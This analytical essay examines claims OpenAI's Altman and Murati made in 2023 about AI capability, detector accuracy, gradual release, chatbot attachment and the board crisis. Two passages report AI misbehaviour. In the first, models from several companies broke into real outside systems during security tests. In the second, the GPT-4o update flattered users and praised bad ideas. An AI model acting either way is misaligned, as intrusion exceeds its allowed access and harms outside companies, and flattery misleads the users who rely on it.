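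AI has gone beyond exam questions in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. Most of the scores OpenAI lists for this tier match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so Astra probably missed only one. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. According to OpenAI, the best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

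On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct after several independent checks, described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz mentioned the proof in passing in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and returned to it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

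Experts had been trying to prove that conjecture for 167 years, so Altman's claim no longer holds for proving theorems. Mathematicians still contribute, as Alpöge did by steering the work, but this is a much smaller advantage than being better than the machine at proofs.

The evidence from medicine is less decisive. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Microsoft's first comparison, in June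 2025, did not include these more typical cases. On the journal's cases, the system scored 85.5% and the physicians about 20%, but the physicians had to work without textbooks or search tools.

These results are strong evidence against what Altman said in 2014, because deciding what to ask and which test to order takes judgment. They are weaker evidence about his 2023 claim, because a generalist would in practice refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, and Microsoft did not test cardiologists on heart cases or neurologists on brain cases. Simulated cases also don't test a doctor's ability to examine or reassure a patient. Altman was happy to leave customer support to AI but would not trust ChatGPT with his medical fate, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks some jobs will be totally, totally gone*.

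### The "99% reliable" image detector

Murati said that OpenAI planned to release its image detector to the public, but gave no date. The company had reason to be careful, because the detector for AI-written text it released in January 2023 had caught only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew that tool in July 2023.

As first published, Metz's Bloomberg report *OpenAI claims that tool to detect AI-generated images is 99% accurate* applied Murati's figure to any AI-made picture. A correction then limited it to DALL-E 3. In May 2024, OpenAI reported in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* that its detector caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images but only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that were not AI-made.

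Murati's figure was about right for OpenAI's own images but badly wrong for AI images in general. OpenAI said cropping and compression had little effect on the detector's accuracy, though other changes could reduce it.

Even for DALL-E 3 images, "99% reliable" can mislead. If 1,000 of 100,000 images were AI-made, a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the images correctly but catch none of the AI-made ones. Judging a detector therefore requires both the share of AI images it catches and its false positive rate, the share of genuine images it wrongly flags.

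If a detector catches 99% of the AI images and has a 1% false positive rate, it correctly flags 990 of the 1,000. It also flags 1% of the 99,000 genuine images, which is another 990. Half of the pictures it flags are genuine. The table compares this with OpenAI's published rates, taking the false positive rate as 0.5%:

| Detector and source of the 1,000 AI images | AI images flagged | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
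|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false positives | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| OpenAI's detector, all from DALL-E 3 | 980 | 495 | 66% |
| OpenAI's detector, all from other companies | 50 to 100 | 495 | 9% to 17% |

The accuracy of a detector's flags depends as much on the share of AI images as on the detector. If half of the 100,000 images were AI-made, the detector with 99% detection and 1% false positives would be right about 99% of the images it flagged. A newspaper checking a handful of suspicious pictures is much closer to that situation than a social network scanning every photo its users upload.

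In May 2024, OpenAI invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to the detector, but did not release it to the public. That February, it had begun attaching a record of origin to DALL-E 3 images, using a standard called C2PA. The record can identify an image without guesswork, but taking a screenshot removes it.

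## Safety, attachment to chatbots and the November board crisis

Murati told the Tech Live audience that the first concrete safety measure was to release the technology, "slowly making contact with reality". According to PYMNTS, she meant learning how it affected particular uses and industries and then dealing with the consequences. She and Altman also wanted developers to share safety techniques and wanted regulation to keep pace. Jones paraphrased Altman as saying that the things people worry about in theory don't always happen in practice.

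OpenAI had some experience to support that remark. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages instead, and that November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But "don't always" is a very weak claim, because a single feared harm that never appears makes it true. Murati's policy needs a much stronger claim to support it.

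### The case for gradual release

Murati told the venture capital firm a16z that putting tools in many people's hands to "see what happens" had been OpenAI's strategy from the beginning. As an argument about safety, it has three premises:

1. Real use reveals harms that testing misses.
2. The early harms are small enough to correct.
3. Releases come slowly enough for the developer to learn from one before the next.

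Real use did expose a fault in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version flattered users, praising bad ideas and encouraging their doubts and anger. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour flattery. It promised to make such behaviour a reason to block future launches.

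This episode supports Murati less than it seems to. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Contact with real users did expose the problem, but it had first helped to cause it and to persuade OpenAI to launch. Flattery was also a foreseeable harm, and OpenAI could have tested for it. Three days after the Tech Live interview, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues posted *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

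OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by then, so even a fault that lasts less than a week can reach many people. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo decisions people made on its advice. GPT-2 was much safer to experiment with because hardly anyone used it.

OpenAI has also sped up its releases. It tested GPT-4 for about six months before the model came out in March 2023. In autumn 2026, it released GPT-6.2 less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. That gap is long enough to notice flattery, which users complain about at once, but too short to find out whether a model makes people lonelier or changes who gets hired.

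The most awkward cases for the argument happened before release. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In December, Reuters reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had done the same.

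Gradual release is based on the assumption that a developer can limit the harm a model does by limiting who uses it. In these incidents, nobody outside the companies was using the models, yet outsiders were still harmed. Better isolation of the tests would have helped, but a policy about when to release a product doesn't provide that.

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably reply that no company can hire enough testers to match millions of curious users. Altman said on New York magazine's *On With Kara Swisher* (2023) that seeing how people "hack, jailbreak, whatever" was "super-valuable". Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, argued at an OpenAI event in February 2026 that safety is partly a social problem, so the public should help decide which risks are acceptable. People can hardly judge the risks of a technology they have never used. The alternative was to build in secret and release a far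 more capable system all at once. That would also have involved tests, and perhaps worse accidents with less public scrutiny.

That reply is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't justify the speed. OpenAI found "slowly" the hardest part of Murati's answer to keep to. Altman seems to have changed his view on speed since then. In September 2026, Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report that he and other chief executives were calling for a slowdown, citing safety concerns and past incidents.

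### Personality without "person-ness"

Stern also asked about people forming deep bonds with bots. Altman had "deep misgivings" about a future in which everyone is very close to AI friends and no closer to human ones, though he accepted that other people might want it. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has 'deep misgivings' about people becoming friends with AI* (2023) has the fullest version of his answer. He said OpenAI avoided giving ChatGPT a human name and made clear to users that they weren't talking to a person.

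Altman approved of personalisation and personality in chatbots and objected only to person-ness, but he didn't define any of these terms. Personalisation presumably means the bot adapts to its user, for instance by remembering that they are vegetarian. Personality is a consistent manner, such as dry or cheerful. Person-ness is the impression that the bot is somebody with feelings and a life of their own.

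Enough of the first two can produce the third, even if the distinction makes sense in theory. A bot that remembers your divorce and asks about it every evening in the same warm voice will seem like a person, whatever its name is. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, was more relaxed about this at the same conference. He described Meta's main assistant as neutral but saw "room for more expression and more playfulness". Meta was then promoting the idea of chatbots with celebrities' faces.

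OpenAI was already moving towards a more human product. The actor Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI that a lonely man falls in love with in the film *Her*, said in May 2024 that Altman had asked her to be a voice of ChatGPT. She said he had made the request in September 2023, a month before Tech Live, and told her that her voice would comfort people. She declined. When Murati presented GPT-4o's new voice mode in May 2024, it laughed, changed its tone and flirted a little, and Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson objected that one of the voices, Sky, sounded like her own. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson.

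Whoever is right about Sky, that post is hard to reconcile with a policy against person-ness. OpenAI knew the risk and warned in its GPT-4o system card, published that August, that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human company.

In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman said he wanted ChatGPT to remember the context of a user's entire life, an extreme form of personalisation. He said at the same event that young people "don't really make life decisions" without asking ChatGPT, and PC Gamer noted that he offered this as an example of a "cool" use. He still had some misgivings. He told Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, that he didn't know what would happen if children had more AI friends than human ones, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Parents*.

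People's strong attachment to chatbots became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", Barchart reported. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

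Windows Central quoted Altman as saying that "way under 1 percent" of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is consistent with his figure. But ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

In the same remarks, Altman predicted that other companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" and promised, "You will not see us do that." Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025, but OpenAI missed that date. The plan didn't strictly break his promise, because permitting erotic writing is different from building a seductive character. The same announcement said that ChatGPT should "act like a friend" if a user wanted it to. That is much closer to a reversal of what he said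 on stage, where he treated person-ness as something OpenAI should avoid.

The best recent survey gives his original worry some support. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so for most, AI friends have not replaced human ones. The survey can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots, and both could easily be true.

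The courts may have to decide who is responsible in the worst cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the states prove them, they will have shown that some early harms of releasing the technology were not small and could not be corrected.

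### What was happening inside OpenAI

Altman and Murati appeared united on stage. Most of what the public now knows about their relationship at the time comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed against the company in 2024 over its shift to operating for profit. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, after several former executives and directors had testified under oath.

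Murati had been unhappy with Altman's management for more than a year before the interview. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring concerns about her work to her directly so she didn't hear them from others.

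By November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). According to a fuller version of the story on Republic World, he discussed the removal with Murati after the two had talked about Altman's behaviour "for a long time". She also gave him screenshots, which he put into a 52-page memo for the independent directors.

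It is less clear when Murati spoke to the board. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she approached it with concerns "in the weeks before" the firing. The interview took place 31 days before the firing, so she could have done this before or after Tech Live. Murati disputed part of this account in a note to staff, saying that directors had come to her and that she had told them nothing Altman didn't already know.

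| Whom Murati told | What she told them | By 17 October 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Written complaints about shifting priorities and about his going around her | Yes, in September 2022 |
| Sutskever | Her account of Altman's behaviour, with screenshots | The conversations almost certainly; the screenshots possibly |
| Other directors | Criticism of Altman's management | Uncertain |

Murati told the board that Altman's style had caused years of dysfunction and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept going over her head to him, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

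### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

One allegation concerns safety more directly. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need that review. She then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Windows Central, retelling the Journal's reporting, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced three weeks after Tech Live.

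Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman told her something that Kwon didn't support. It is weaker evidence that Altman meant to deceive her, since he could have misunderstood the legal advice. It also doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but he conceded in a deposition that he had heard about it from Murati, hadn't asked Kwon, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

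Directors had a separate complaint about earlier changes to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Helen Toner, an independent director, later learned that it had approved only one.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

On 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley signed the document that removed Altman. The announcement the next day said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had significantly strengthened the board's own concerns, which included Altman's resistance to oversight and manipulation of board processes.

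Accounts differ on how much AI safety contributed to Altman's firing. Fortune (2025) wrote that people initially attributed it to concerns about his leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety". Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Emmett Shear, who replaced her as interim chief after two days, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors probably no longer believed what Altman told them, and thought he had misreported safety approvals, among other things. Some of them cared about this because of what OpenAI was trying to build. Farrow and Marantz (2026) report in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* that Sutskever told a director he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button".

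Altman told the comedian Trevor Noah that on the morning after his dismissal he wrote down what he could learn for a time when others might blame him "like I'm blaming the board right now" (Fortune, 2023). He had also quarrelled with Toner. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman discussed with Sutskever whether she should leave the board. In March 2024 he apologised for how he had handled a conflict with a former director he believed had been harming the company.

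The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's firing for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the old board. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That finding deserves some weight, because the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. But according to Farrow and Marantz, WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and wrote no report, so outsiders can't check how it dealt with the disputed safety approvals.

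Murati's conduct makes more sense if she wanted Altman to be better managed rather than replaced. She testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but also that she wanted him to stay and feared that OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In June 2026 Murati still said that OpenAI would probably have collapsed if she hadn't acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

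No evidence so far links anything Altman or Murati said at Tech Live to Altman's dismissal. Neither the board's statements nor the published accounts of the testimony mention the interview. Sutskever's doubts were at least a year old, and Murati's also began before the interview. The nearest connection is the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's best-known case of letting the public try something and seeing what happened. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors.
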